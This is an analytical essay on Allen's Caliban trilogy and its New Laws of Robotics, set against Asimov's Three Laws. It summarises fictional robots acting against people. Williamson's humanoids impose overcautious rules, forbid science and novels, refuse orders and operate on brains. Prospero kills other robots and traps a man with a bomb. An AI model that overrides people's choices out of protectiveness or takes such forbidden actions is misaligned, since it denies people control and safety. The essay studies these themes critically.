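# Roger MacBride Allen's New Laws of Robotics in the Caliban Trilogy

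## What are the Caliban novels, and what world do they start from?

The Caliban trilogy consists of *Caliban* (1993), *Inferno* (1994) and *Utopia* (1996), science fiction novels by the American writer Roger MacBride Allen. They are set in the future history of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, where robots serve people and cannot knowingly harm them. Allen adds two new kinds of robot to that world. New Law robots must cooperate with humans but need not obey them, and Caliban, the title character of the first book, has no built-in laws at all. Each novel is a mystery, like Asimov's robot novels, and together they follow the attempt to save a dying planet called Inferno.

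### The Three Laws and the positronic brain

Asimov first gave all three of the Three Laws of Robotics together in "Runaround", a short story of 1942. Manufacturers in his stories build them into almost every robot. Slightly shortened, they run:

1. No robot may injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order would break the First Law.
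3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

The Three Laws are listed in order of priority. A robot will walk into a fire if someone tells it to, because obedience outranks self-preservation. It will refuse to push a person into the fire, no matter who tells it to, and it will abandon any errand to pull a person out. This duty to rescue comes from the second half of the First Law, the inaction clause. Asimov said he included the clause because of Arthur Hugh Clough's poem "The Latest Decalogue", which mocks people who think it is enough not to kill and see no need to "strive officiously to keep alive".

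The laws cover only what a robot knows. In Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley points out that a robot could innocently poison someone if nobody told it what it was adding to the food. A robot that cannot satisfy the First Law, or discovers that it has broken it, may also suffer a mental collapse that permanently ruins its brain. More advanced models can usually avoid this by choosing the less harmful course. Allen uses both the ignorance and the collapse in his plots.

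The laws are built into the positronic brain, the standard robot brain of Asimov's universe. In the early stories they are safeguards that engineers design carefully and could, unwisely, alter. Asimov later made them part of the mathematics underlying the whole brain, so nobody could design a working brain without them. A roboticist in *The Caves of Steel* (1954) thinks it would take a century just to work out the theory again from scratch. Allen starts from this later position. *A review by smcleish* (2002) explains that in the first Caliban novel the laws are so deep in the positronic design that new laws require new hardware. Allen therefore introduces the gravitonic brain, a new type in which a designer can change the laws or leave them out.

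### Inferno, its Spacers and its Settlers

People left Earth in two waves. The Spacers, who descend from the first emigrants, live very long lives and leave almost all work to robots. The Settlers descend from people who left much later, after the Spacers lifted an embargo on new colonies from Earth, and they reject robots altogether. The two peoples dislike each other, and each thinks the other's way of life is wrong.

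Inferno is a Spacer planet, and its people call themselves Infernals. Their ancestors terraformed it, engineering its climate and living things so that humans could settle there, but they did the job only marginally well. By the time of *Caliban*, the ecology is heading for collapse. According to Publishers Weekly's *Caliban* (1993), a review from the month of publication, the Infernals depend so heavily on robot servants that they have lost even the motivation to save their own world. So they bring in Settlers, who have no robots and run large projects themselves, to stabilise the ecology. The Infernals find this humiliating because the Settlers' way of life is a rebuke to their own.

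Inferno is full of robots that the First Law forbids to stand by while a human comes to harm, yet the planet is dying around the humans they look after. The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought Allen missed chances to explore how that could happen. One answer is that a robot can catch a person who is about to fall, but has nothing so definite to act on when a population loses, over generations, the will to look after itself. Every service the robots perform makes that loss a little worse.

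Six characters carry most of the story:

- Fredda Leving is Inferno's most gifted roboticist, the head of Leving Labs, and the designer of both Caliban and the New Law robots.
- Alvar Kresh is the sheriff of Hades, the city where the trilogy opens. By the third novel he is governor of Inferno and married to Leving.
- Donald is Kresh's police robot, a Three-Law robot who loathes Caliban because Caliban is capable of killing a human.
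- Caliban is the No Law robot, an experiment that Leving built to discover laws of his own and never meant to let out of the laboratory.
- Prospero is a New Law robot and the nearest thing the New Law robots have to a leader.
- Simcor Beddle leads the Ironheads, the Infernal movement that wants more Three-Law robots and no New Law robots.

The names Caliban and Prospero come from Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, in which Prospero is the master and Caliban the slave. In Allen's trilogy, both are robots made by a human, Leving, and neither owns the other.

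### The three plots

*Caliban* begins with an attack on Leving in her laboratory that nearly kills her and leaves her with no memory of it. The evidence points to a robot, which ought to be impossible. Caliban has walked out into the city and spends two days running from the police, and his behaviour repeatedly shows that he does not know the Three Laws. Kresh is slow to accept what this means. He also has to deal with false clues from both Leving Labs and the Settlers' leader, Tonya Welton, as Dunn (1999) recounts in *Caliban, by Roger MacBride-Allen*. The reader learns only about halfway through that the laboratory has also been making New Law robots. Kresh and Donald finally stage a test that exposes a different robot as the attacker when it imitates the First Law a moment too late.

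The murder in *Inferno* comes halfway through the book. The victim is Chanto Grieg, the planet's governor, who is giving a party at his official residence on Purgatory, an island that the Settlers control and use as their terraforming base. Almost everyone with a reason to kill him attends. A brawl breaks out, a stranger slips in, and somebody has already tampered with the robots on duty so that the killer can switch them off. Kresh, who came to protect the governor, has to find the murderer while Settler police and the governor's own Rangers both claim jurisdiction. Suspicion falls on Caliban, and Donald is so sure of his guilt that, in Dunn's reading, he biases the whole investigation. Bisson, in *Isaac Asimov's Inferno*, a review for the British magazine *Vector*, describes a planet already close to civil war between Spacers and Settlers, so blaming the wrong suspect would be dangerous.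 Kresh clears Caliban, solves the case and later becomes governor.

*Utopia* opens five years into Kresh's governorship. Efforts to repair the climate are going fairly well, though many people still expect them to fail. Davlo Lentrall, an astrophysicist, proposes a faster method: drop a comet on the planet to form a northern polar sea. The comet would land almost on top of Valhalla, the city where the New Law robots live. Welton, who has seen such schemes go wrong elsewhere, sends agents to seize Lentrall and destroy his data. When Lentrall and Leving then try to recover the comet's position from the memory of Lentrall's robot Kaelor, Kaelor kills himself because the information might lead to human deaths. The data turn up elsewhere, and Kresh consults Unit Dee, the robotic mind that helps run the terraforming. Dee's operators have told her that Inferno is only a simulation, so that the First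 Law will not stop her from taking risks with real people. She judges that the comet has a good chance of working, and Kresh goes ahead.

Beddle sees the evacuation as an opportunity and sets out with a burrowing bomb to destroy Valhalla before the New Law robots can leave. He disappears on the way. When Donald hears of it, the First Law compels him to send robots to search and to tell Dee the truth in the hope of stopping the comet. Dee shuts down. Caliban works out what has happened and finds Beddle in Valhalla, where Prospero is holding him in a trap that will set off the bomb if Beddle tries to escape. Prospero has arranged the trap so that, by his own reckoning, he will not have injured anyone. Caliban can save only one of them. He kills Prospero and gets Beddle out. Dee, who has recovered and now believes Beddle is safe, brings the comet down.

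### How the books came to be published

Ace Books of New York published all three novels, and Millennium published them in Britain. Their full titles are *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*, *Isaac Asimov's Inferno* and *Isaac Asimov's Utopia*, although Allen wrote them. The first appeared as a trade paperback in March 1993.

The series came from Byron Preiss, a book packager. A packager thinks up a book or series, hires the writers and supplies the result to a publisher. Preiss had used Asimov's name before, on *Isaac Asimov's Robot City* and its sequels, twelve short novels by various writers that his company produced between 1987 and 1990. Asimov supplied the premise and acted as a consultant. People in the trade called this kind of work sharecropping, because one author farms another's land, and Bisson refers to the Preiss operation as a "sharecropping factory". Allen was an established writer of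 space adventure when he joined it. Before *Caliban*, his novel *The Modular Man* (1992), about people who move their minds into machines, had appeared with an essay by Asimov on intelligent robots.

In *Utopia*, a review of the third novel, Silver reports that Asimov approved Allen's outline for the whole trilogy shortly before his death. *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*, a collectors' catalogue record, has nearly the same sentence, so the two may well share a source. Nothing contradicts the claim, though, and the SF Encyclopedia's *Allen, Roger MacBride* calls the first book an "authorized" sequel. Asimov died on 6 April 1992, eleven months before *Caliban* was published. Any approval he gave was of a plan, and it doesn't show who came up with the ideas in it.

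### Who devised the New Laws?

Asimov credited the original Three Laws to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, and Campbell credited them to Asimov, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac*. Credit for the New Laws is unclear for a different reason. There are three accounts of their origin, and Asimov gets less credit in each than in the one before.

The strongest claim about the New Laws' origin is that Asimov came up with them. The synopsis in Worlds Without End's *Isaac Asimov's Inferno*, which reads like a publisher's blurb, states that "Asimov proposed the New Laws to Roger MacBride Allen". The cover text of *Utopia*, reproduced by the bookseller and cataloguer Neil Holford, contains the same words. This is weak evidence, because cover copy exists to sell books and Asimov's name was the main selling point of these. Whoever wrote the *Utopia* text also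 did not know the novel well, since it calls Caliban a New Law robot and says the New Law robots are unaware of the comet plan, which an informant tells them about early in the book. The publishers' copy is also inconsistent. The blurb in Open Library's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* describes the novel as a challenge to the Three Laws that Asimov "welcomed and sanctioned", which fits poorly with his having proposed it himself.

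A milder version is that Allen worked out the New Laws in discussion with Asimov. The introduction to *Caliban* reportedly gives this account. The blurb's claim that Allen wrote the book with Asimov's "cooperation" lends it some further support, though Asimov may have done no more than read an outline and agree to it.

In the most modest version, Allen rethought the laws himself, with Asimov's permission. People often cite an encyclopedia of science fiction for this version, but the SF Encyclopedia's entry on Allen does not go that far. It says only that *Caliban* "rings further changes" on plots that Asimov built around his laws, and does not say who drafted the new ones.

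The second version is the most credible, if only because an introduction is a more reliable source than a blurb. The third could also be true, since Allen could have drafted the laws himself, discussed them with Asimov and had his permission to use them. Asimov's approval of the outline is the best-supported part of the story, and if the outline included the New Laws, he approved them too. He may plausibly have done more, since he was a working consultant on the earlier Preiss series. Asimov had certainly already used one idea in the New Laws, which is to drop the inaction clause. He tried it on a group of robots in his story "Little Lost Robot", decades before Allen wrote about Inferno.

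## What do the New Laws say, and how do they differ from the Three Laws?

Fredda Leving wrote the New Laws to replace Asimov's three outright. The table sets the two codes side by side, with slightly shortened exceptions.

| | Three Laws | New Laws |
|---|---|---|
| First | A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let a human being come to harm. | A robot may not injure a human being. |
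| Second | A robot must obey the orders of human beings, unless an order would break the First Law. | A robot must cooperate with human beings, unless cooperation would break the First Law. |
| Third | A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law. | A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First Law. |
| Fourth | (none) | A robot may do anything it likes, unless that would break the First, Second or Third Law. |

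Reviewers and fans quote the first three New Laws in the same words, with only minor differences in punctuation, but they quote the Fourth in two versions. TV Tropes's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*, a page by fans of the books, has "anything it likes", while The Science Fiction Review's *Isaac Asimov’s Inferno by Roger MacBride Allen* has "as it likes". The difference doesn't change the law's meaning, because both versions include the same exception and use the word "may". Some summaries loosely describe the Fourth Law as instructing a robot to do whatever it likes. That would be a different law, since it would order the robot to have preferences and act on them.

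### What changes in each law

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* notes that the New First Law drops the second half of Asimov's version, the inaction clause. Asimov's First Law could both stop a robot from acting and make it act. The New First Law, by itself, can only stop a robot from acting, because a robot can always obey it by standing still.

The New Second Law replaces obedience with cooperation. Cooperation requires a joint activity, not just a person giving an order, so a New Law robot has to know what the human is trying to achieve before it can tell what the law requires. Bisson's review of *Inferno* draws the same contrast between laws that depend on cooperative activity and laws that consist of imperatives. The New Laws don't define cooperation, which causes much of the trouble in the trilogy.

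The New Third Law still requires a robot to protect itself, but it drops the original's exception for human orders and keeps only the one for the First Law. Under the Three Laws, a human can order a robot not to resist destruction, to destroy itself, or even to take itself apart as far as possible, as Clarke (1993) explains in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an analysis for computer professionals. Asimov softened this in places. A robot need not destroy itself if doing so would harm a human, and it can generally ask the person to clarify the order.

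In *Caliban*, gangs of Settlers exploit this rule for sport. Blasting a robot that cannot fight back is too easy for them, so they try to talk it into killing itself. According to TV Tropes, this takes some skill because they have to override the robot's other priorities, such as its duties to its owner. This would not work on a New Law robot, which could refuse, hide or run away. Clarke points out that a robot under the First Law can defend itself against humans only if it is fast and deft enough to do so without injuring anyone, and the New Laws keep that limit.

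The Fourth Law has no counterpart in Asimov's code. Its exception names all three of the laws above it, so it ranks last.

Neither the Three Laws nor the New Laws define a human being, so a robot under either code could kill people if its makers gave it a narrow enough definition. In Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985), the overseer robots of the planet Solaria can kill visitors because their makers taught them that only people with a Solarian accent are human. Tonya Welton, the Settlers' leader, mentions these robots in *Caliban* during a conversation about whether anyone could build a killer robot.

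Neither code protects robots from one another. This matters more under the New Laws, because a New Law robot has time of its own and may do anything the first three New Laws don't forbid. None of the four New Laws plainly forbids Prospero's killings of other robots in *Utopia*, where he shoots Ironhead leader Simcor Beddle's robot escorts in the back of the head and kills New Law robots in Valhalla the same way.

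### Four orders, given to both robots

A Three-Law robot that is told to bring tea must bring it. It may ask what kind, and it must abandon the errand to help if someone nearby starts to choke, but it may not refuse because it would rather do something else. A New Law robot must not scald anyone, but it must bring the tea only if doing so counts as cooperating. Fetching tea probably counts when the robot and the person are working a long shift on the same job, but this is less clear when the person simply doesn't want to get up. If it doesn't count, the Fourth Law applies, and the robot may bring the tea or leave it.

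The order to hold a boat's anchor line all day comes from *Caliban*. Leving says she has seen people make capable robots stand underwater and hold a sailboat's anchor line. She also knows a woman who keeps one robot just to brush her teeth, and it holds the brush between brushings.

The Three-Law robot must hold the line until someone tells it to stop, even if the water slowly ruins the robot. It must let go to save a drowning swimmer, unless that would put the people on the boat in worse danger. The New Law robot arguably has to help keep the boat where it is, but it does not have to hold the line itself. It may tie the line to a rock, which would serve the sailor's purpose just as well, and then spend the day as it likes. If the water would destroy the robot, its Third Law gives it a reason to insist on the rock.

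A Three-Law robot ordered to walk into a furnace must do so, provided that its destruction would harm nobody, whereas a New Law robot must stay out. An order alone does not bind a New Law robot, and unless the person has some joint purpose in mind, there is nothing to cooperate with and only the robot's duty to protect itself applies. The Third Law makes self-protection a duty by using "must", where the Fourth uses "may". A New Law robot that had grown tired of existing could not choose to walk into the furnace, because the Fourth Law does not permit anything that would break the Third.

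Finally, if someone orders a Three-Law robot to hold a person down so that someone else can hit them, the robot must refuse. As Clarke notes, the First Law prevents people from using a robot as an accomplice in battery. The inaction clause also requires the robot to try to stop the beating. The robot can't excuse itself by reasoning that its own grip hurts nobody, because it would still be allowing the punch to land.

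Whether a New Law robot may hold someone still while another person hits them depends on whether holding counts as injuring, because the robot has only the ban on injuring to guide it. On any ordinary understanding it does count, and few courts would excuse a defendant who had only done the holding. The robot must therefore refuse. It may also try to stop the attacker without injuring him, but it does not have to.

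On a narrower reading, only the robot's own blows count as harm. The First Law would then allow the hold, and the Second Law might even seem to require it, since the attacker is a human who wants help. But the victim is human too, and the robot cannot cooperate with both. The New Laws have no rule for choosing between people who want opposite things. Prospero relies on the narrow reading in *Utopia* when he sets his trap for Beddle.

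### When cooperation is dangerous

Asimov's laws rank a robot's own survival last. In the New Laws, cooperation and self-protection rank equally, because each gives way only to the First Law.

This causes a problem whenever a joint task is dangerous. Suppose a pumping station in the terraforming works is flooding, and the engineers ask a New Law robot to help them by closing a valve in a chamber that may collapse. No human will get hurt whatever the robot does, so the First Law does not apply. The Second Law requires the robot to cooperate and makes no exception for danger to the robot, while the Third Law requires it to protect itself and makes no exception for cooperation. If the laws are read literally, the robot breaks one of them whether it enters the chamber or stays out.

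Leving's wording suggests that the lower-numbered New Law does not automatically win a conflict, though that would be the simplest rule. Asimov did not rely on numbering to set priorities. His Third Law explicitly yields to the Second, and Leving removed that clause. If cooperation still outranked survival, the removal would have achieved nothing, and robot bashers could again make robots destroy themselves for sport by calling it cooperation.

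Alternatively, a request to die might never count as a request for cooperation, because partners do not treat each other as disposable. This resolves the furnace case but helps less with the valve, where the chamber might have a one in twenty chance of collapsing. People often cooperate on jobs that carry some risk of death. At some point the risk becomes too much to ask of a partner, and the New Laws don't specify where.

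So the robot has to weigh the task against the danger. Asimov's robots sometimes do this too, even though their laws are ranked. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool, but they give the order without much emphasis. The robot is expensive, so its makers have given it an unusually strong Third Law. Because there is danger near the pool, the robot ends up circling it at the distance where the weak order and the strong urge to survive balance out. One of the men breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger. The First Law then overrides everything else, and the robot comes to rescue him.

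A New Law robot could get stuck like this more easily, because its two laws have equal priority from the start. Walking into danger to attract its attention would not fix the problem, because a New Law robot has no duty to rescue anyone.

The gap may be deliberate. People do not rank helpfulness and survival in a fixed order, and a human worker in the flooded station would weigh the importance of the valve against the risk of the roof collapsing. Leaving the two laws unranked gives the robot the same decision. Unlike with a Three-Law robot, however, the engineers cannot know in advance whether it will go in.

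Reviewers disagree about whether this looseness is a fault. Dunn thought the New Laws so vague that a robot like Prospero could interpret them to mean anything, and he approved of getting rid of the New Law robots. The Science Fiction Review suspected that Allen had made his laws ambiguous on purpose, to exploit them as Asimov did. Asimov was open about this, and in a passage that Clarke quotes, he recalls his relief that he could always find a new angle in the 61 words of the Three Laws. That is a good reason for a novelist to write vague laws, but hardly one for Leving, who has to build the robots.

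### Does the Fourth Law add anything?

The Fourth Law looks logically redundant. It permits a robot to do only what the first three New Laws do not forbid, which the robot would already be free to do without it. A Three-Law robot likewise breaks no law by going for a walk when it has no orders to carry out and nobody to rescue.

The Fourth Law might still be useful as a notice to humans. Spacers assume that an idle robot is waiting for its next order. The law makes explicit that once a New Law robot has cooperated, protected itself and injured nobody, it owes no further service and may spend the rest of its time as it likes.

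A more ambitious interpretation starts from the idea that laws in these stories are part of the machinery that produces a robot's behaviour. A robot does not look them up and decide whether to comply, and a proper Asimov robot should never even think of breaking one. In such machinery, a prohibition can block an action and a duty can prompt one, but it is hard to see what a bare permission could do. So if the Fourth Law has any effect on the robot's brain, it probably supplies the likes that the robot is free to act on.

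Donald, Kresh's police robot, thinks similarly. According to The Science Fiction Review, he argues in chapter 11 of *Inferno* that the Fourth Law causes robots to create desires to use up their free time. The woman's toothbrush robot also has hours of free time, but for a Three-Law robot that is only time between orders. A New Law robot may spend the time as it likes, which requires it to have desires of its own. The reviewer suggests that this may be why so many New Law robots try to flee Purgatory, the island where built-in range restrictors confine them.

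Donald is biased against robots without the Three Laws. He calls any such robot a "pseudo-robot", and it suits him to think that their wishes are a malfunction. A captive worker's wish to leave an island also needs no special explanation. Caliban is the best evidence against Donald's view. He has no Fourth Law and still acts for reasons of his own, so a robot can evidently have wishes without a law that calls for them.

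In *Inferno*, Caliban gives Donald's side some support when he tells Prospero that robots cannot care about anything outside themselves, their programming or their laws. If he is right, whatever a New Law robot likes must come from one of those three sources, and the Fourth Law is an obvious candidate. But a wish for safety or freedom could also come from the robot itself.

The novels treat the New Law robots' wishes as real. The robots pay smugglers to get them off Purgatory, they build a hidden city, and Prospero plans a seaport near the edge of the comet's crater. It remains unclear whether the Fourth Law gave them these ambitions or only allowed them. If it only allowed them, Leving could have left the law out and built much the same robots.

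### Why the New Laws needed a new brain

Leving could not have installed her laws in a positronic brain, because its hardware contains the Three Laws and roboticists have spent hundreds of years building on that design. According to TV Tropes, the characters explain that anyone who wanted different laws would have to discard that work and reinvent robotics from scratch.

For that reason the New Laws were only an intellectual exercise until another roboticist invented the gravitonic brain, in which the laws are part of the software. A minor drawback is that the new brain takes a long and unpredictable time to start up, whereas a positronic brain starts almost at once.

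smcleish considers all this the major flaw of *Caliban*. Real computers keep hardware and software apart, so engineers who wanted new laws could surely move the old ones into software, or redesign the part of the positronic brain that held them. Either would be easier than changing the laws and inventing an unfamiliar brain at the same time. The review also points out that robots freeze up when their laws conflict, which looks more like a software fault than a hardware one.

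This is a fair description of real computers, but it fits Asimov's robots less well. In his later stories, the laws are part of the mathematics of the whole brain, so an engineer can't remove them separately, and the sentences people quote are only a translation of that mathematics. Readers may find this far-fetched, but Allen inherited the premise from Asimov.

The reviewer smcleish also argues that the hardest part of making a computer follow the laws would be giving it usable definitions of words like "human" and "harm". A new brain does not help with that, because Leving's laws still depend on "human being" and "injure", and she has added "cooperate" and "likes", which are no easier to define.

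The gravitonic brain is arguably a bigger change than the New Laws themselves. Anyone who met a positronic robot knew what it would not do, whereas a gravitonic robot's limits depend on what its maker chose to put in. Kresh sees the danger early, and sarcastically asks one of the scientists whether they just give the robot a piece of paper with the laws on it and hope it reads them before it goes out and attacks someone. His question comes close to describing Ariel, the robot that turns out to have attacked Leving. She is a second No Law robot, and she learned the Three Laws for an experiment without being bound by them.

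Dunn has another worry about *Inferno*, where gravitonic brains seem to be on the market. If manufacturers add the laws only after building the brain, a criminal could leave them out and build an underground army of robots like Caliban. Dunn is surprised that nobody in the book has thought of this.

Because Leving changed the brain and the laws together, it is also hard to tell which explains her robots' behavior. For example, a Three-Law robot cannot lie unless the First or Second Law compels it strongly enough, while New Law robots and Caliban can lie when they choose. TV Tropes leaves open whether this comes from the laws or from the greater flexibility of the gravitonic brain. Caliban's ability to lie without any laws is consistent with both explanations, because he and the New Law robots share the gravitonic brain and also have no duty to obey. For a robot that must obey, a question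 is in effect an order to answer. Separating the two explanations would take a gravitonic robot with the original Three Laws.

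## Why does the robots' designer want to end obedience?

Fredda Leving, a brilliant roboticist, began to question the Three Laws one morning when her robot was not available to dress her and she did not know how to put on her own clothes. According to TV Tropes, this led her to question almost everything about Spacer society and to write the New Laws.

Leving argues her case in two public lectures in *Caliban*. In the first, on what robots are good for, she describes a planet where robots do so much that most people do nothing, do not know how to do anything and could not look after themselves. She concludes that humans are not good for much. In the second, she criticises the Three Laws and presents the New Laws, and a riot follows.

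Readers disagree about whether the lectures work as fiction. Dunn thought they brought the book to a halt. Terry Mulcahy (2017), in a Goodreads review, did not believe a hostile audience would sit still for so long. The Science Fiction Review enjoyed the analysis of the Three Laws. Jimm Wetherbee (2011), also on Goodreads, found the lectures lively and compared them to an essay on how slavery harms both slave and master.

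### The argument

Reduced to its steps, Leving's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Three-Law robots do whatever people ask and prevent any harm they can see coming.
2. People who never have to do anything, or face any danger, lose the skill to act and eventually the wish to.
3. Spacers have lived this way for generations, and now their planet is dying because they lack the will to save it.
4. Robots are thinking beings, and it is wrong to waste or destroy a thinking being on a whim.
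5. The Three Laws leave a robot no way to refuse when someone does this.
6. So the Three Laws harm both humans and robots, and roboticists should replace them.

Allen gives other evidence for the second and third steps besides Leving's trouble with her clothes. Spacers order robots to write books and paint pictures for them. The population is shrinking, and much of Hades is empty. The most extreme case is a famous art critic whose death Kresh investigated as a young policeman. The critic had become obsessed with doing less and less, until he died of idleness. Kresh remembers the case while he is trying to sleep, and then dreams it from the dying man's point of view.

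Spacer police are an exception. They sometimes have to fly dangerously, which the First Law would not let a robot pilot do, so they fly their own patrol cars and have kept the skill.

Leving argues on the robots' behalf by citing the toothbrush robot and the anchor-line robot, capable machines whose owners use almost none of their abilities. Settler gangs treat robots far worse, talking them into killing themselves.

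Most Spacers would reject the fourth step, since they see robots as tools. Philosophers also disagree about it. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends using intelligent robots as unpaid labour against a consensus that this would be slavery. Wetherbee finds a further argument in the lectures, that treating intelligent beings as goods degrades the people who do it. Someone used to having an intelligent robot do nothing but hold a toothbrush may become careless about other minds too.

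All of this counts against the way Spacers live with their robots, but it counts against obedience only if obedience causes the harm. The inaction clause and the low cost of robot labour are at least two other possible causes.

### Which harms come from obedience?

The gangs' sport depends on robots' obedience. One gang tries it on Caliban, who has no duty to obey, and it goes badly for them. The New Laws would end the sport, but the gangs could still shoot robots. By *Utopia*, some Spacers have also started attacking New Law robots.

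The toothbrush robot's situation depends partly on obedience and partly on a glut of robots. If its owner could afford only one robot, it would obey her just as completely, but she would surely give it more useful work between brushings.

The Second Law is harder to blame for Leving's helplessness. Aristocrats on Earth once had human valets to dress them, and some of them were probably no better than she was at buttoning their own clothes. But valets expect wages and can resign, so few people could become that helpless, whereas almost anyone on Inferno can. Obedience contributes mainly by making servants cheap, because a robot cannot ask for anything in return or leave.

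Wetherbee thinks the lectures' argument has a problem here, because if depending on robots ruined the Spacers, depending on other advanced machines should ruin the Settlers too. Wetherbee asks whether an aircar with a robot pilot is any more decadent than one that can practically fly itself. The patrol cars strengthen this objection, because Settler police can use autopilots while Spacer police have to fly by hand.

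Leving could reply that an autopilot does only one job, while robots also dress people and write their books, and that the Settlers still run large projects for themselves. This is reasonable, but it concerns how much people hand over to machines. A society could hand over just as much to mindless machines, which wouldn't obey anyone in the sense that troubles Leving.

The First Law's inaction clause does a different kind of harm. José Luis Valenciano (2021), in a Spanish review on Goodreads, blames the priority of the First Law for the Infernals' decline. He argues that robots that must prevent harm start to remove every risk, however small, and people gradually lose their initiative and curiosity until they only want things to stay the same. He calls this stagnation the last stage before extinction. Donald's behaviour is a mild example, since he manages Kresh without being ordered to. Another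 Goodreads reader, Utku Demir (2021), noticed that Donald asks Kresh a question to make him drive more slowly.

The art critic's obedient robots let him give up one task after another until it killed him, even though the First Law outranks obedience and should have made them stop him. Perhaps, like the robots that stand by while the planet declines, they saw no single moment of harm to prevent, while refusing him would have upset him immediately. If so, robots with a better grasp of long-term harm might have made him get up.

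Under Leving's solution, a New Law robot would be free to let the critic die. She has to hope that he would never have become so idle if his robots had had other things to do.

The New Laws match her complaints fairly closely, but each leaves part of the problem in place:

| New Law | The harm it is meant to cure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| First: do not injure humans, with no duty to rescue them | Robots protect people so thoroughly that they lose their initiative. | People can still avoid every risk by choice. |
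| Second: cooperate | People hand over whole tasks, and robots spend their lives on trivial ones. | Other cheap machines can do the tasks instead. |
| Third: protect yourself, even against orders | Gangs order robots to destroy themselves. | Gangs can destroy robots by force. |
| Fourth: otherwise do as you like | A robot has no life apart from its service. | Humans may refuse to respect the robot's free time. |

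Also, the New Laws can cure human dependence only where New Law robots replace Three-Law robots. Leving's robots work on the terraforming projects, while the Infernals keep their Three-Law servants at home, so the woman with the toothbrush robot never has to cooperate with anybody.

### What happens when robots protect people but do not obey them?

Ending obedience while keeping the inaction clause would be dangerous. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is about robots of roughly this kind. *Astounding* published it in July 1947, four months after Asimov's "Little Lost Robot". Williamson's robots, called humanoids, have the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm".

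Stoddard (2006) points out in *Perfect Servants* that these duties are almost the same as those in the Three Laws. Even self-preservation follows from them, because a wrecked humanoid could not serve or guard anyone. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, written for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Stoddard describes the story as a look at Asimov's vision of robots from a different angle.

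The main character, Underhill, sells old-fashioned androids in a small town. They are stupid but obedient. In the opening pages, which Barnes & Noble reproduces, his household android clears the table before anyone has eaten, but stops once he gives the order slowly enough. Then the humanoids arrive, and one moves into his house. When he orders it out, it replies that his wife has accepted a free trial and only she can end it. When he asks for doorknobs so that he can get into the bathroom without calling for help, it tells him that human beings no longer need to open doors.

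Life under the humanoids gets much worse, as Variety SF's *Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands"* (2008) recounts. They keep people out of their own kitchens and fit windows that only a humanoid can open. They forbid driving, most active sports and all science, since a laboratory can produce something dangerous. They even object to novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. People who are still unhappy under these restrictions can have brain surgery.

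Nearly all of this comes from the duty to guard people from harm. The doorknobs are an exception, because the humanoid refuses them for a different reason: it says its service covers every task. Obedience causes none of the damage, since Underhill could have had his doorknobs and sent the humanoids away if they had really obeyed him.

Stoddard compares Asimov's robots to government agencies as liberals of the 1940s saw them, faithfully carrying out what voters wanted. Williamson's robots are closer to economic regulation as conservatives saw it, with a duty to protect that overrides everyone's choices. The comparison shows that a promise to obey means little when a duty to protect outranks it and the servant decides what counts as harm.

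Asimov's First Law also outranks obedience, but his robots are usually less intrusive because they tolerate small risks, and when the risk is small, an order can make an overcautious robot back off. Leving had to change both laws to deal with both complaints. If she had replaced only the Second Law, the Infernals would have lost even the ability to order an overcautious robot to back off. If she had dropped only the First Law's inaction clause, as the roboticists do in "Little Lost Robot", people would have been free to take risks, but their robots would still have had to hold toothbrushes and destroy themselves on request.

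Williamson's story supports her change to the First Law better than her change to the Second. The humanoids stop Underhill from working when he wants to, whereas the Infernals are free to cook or paint, but most of them prefer to let their robots do it.

The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, built them because he was sick of war. The story reflects Williamson's own fear, after Hiroshima, that technology developed "with the best intentions" might turn out to be disastrous, according to the encyclopedia article *With Folded Hands*. Sledge gave himself one exemption, so the humanoids may neither help nor hinder him unless he asks. The exemption doesn't allow him to change their directive, and they stop him when he tries.

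The New First Law gives everybody something like Sledge's exemption, since no robot has a duty to interfere with them. Such an exemption can also keep robots from helping. At the end of the story, Sledge becomes very ill, and the humanoids cannot treat him until he gives his up. When he does, they also operate on his brain, and he wakes up happy.

### How do the other characters reply?

Kresh and Donald worry about human safety. For centuries Spacers have shared their homes with machines much stronger than they are, and because of the Three Laws, they have hardly had to think about the danger. Kresh relies on Donald as a police partner and personal servant. Spacers can live this way because they are sure that robots won't harm them, and a robot with different laws, or none, takes away that assurance.

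Leving's own laboratory gives good reason to worry, because even roboticists working on robots that did not have to obey took obedience for granted. They tested Ariel, the No Law robot that attacked Leving, with their standard double-blind procedure, which depends on giving robots strict orders, and did not adapt it for a robot that could ignore orders.

Leving can answer that Ariel's attack is an argument against robots with no laws, and that a New Law robot still may not injure anyone. That is true, but the public would have to trust whoever installs the laws in a gravitonic brain.

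If Donald believes that New Law robots endanger humans, the inaction clause obliges him to oppose them, however good Leving's arguments are. In *Caliban* he still judges Caliban fairly. He nearly destroys himself trying to simulate how a robotic psychopath would behave in Caliban's position, but he draws some useful conclusions about how much of a threat Caliban really is. By *Inferno* he has lost that fairness. His hostility also illustrates a problem with the Three Laws that Leving might have emphasized more. Robots that must protect people will tend to resist any reform that makes people less safe, even if the people want it.

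The Ironheads defend comfort, and according to TV Tropes, their ideal is to have robots wait on them hand and foot. Allen makes fun of this by having them like to brawl, even though their robots have protected them so well that they double up in agony when anyone hits them. Beddle mostly wants power, and staging riots is one of his methods.

Comfort can be defended better than Beddle defends it. Most Infernals are not complaining, and the woman whose robot brushes her teeth presumably likes it. Spacers also live about four times as long as Settlers. Anyone who tells safe, contented people that they have lost their purpose needs to explain why they should want it back.

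Leving has a practical answer on Inferno, where the ecology is collapsing and people who cannot look after themselves will not be comfortable for much longer. But on a Spacer planet with a stable climate, she would instead have to argue that an idle life is bad even for somebody who enjoys it, and many people would disagree.

The Settlers' solution is to have no robots at all. They agree with much of Leving's diagnosis, since they see robots as a threat to human will at best. A ban would deal with both of her complaints, because nobody could depend on robots or mistreat them. It would also avoid the difficulty of writing laws for robots.

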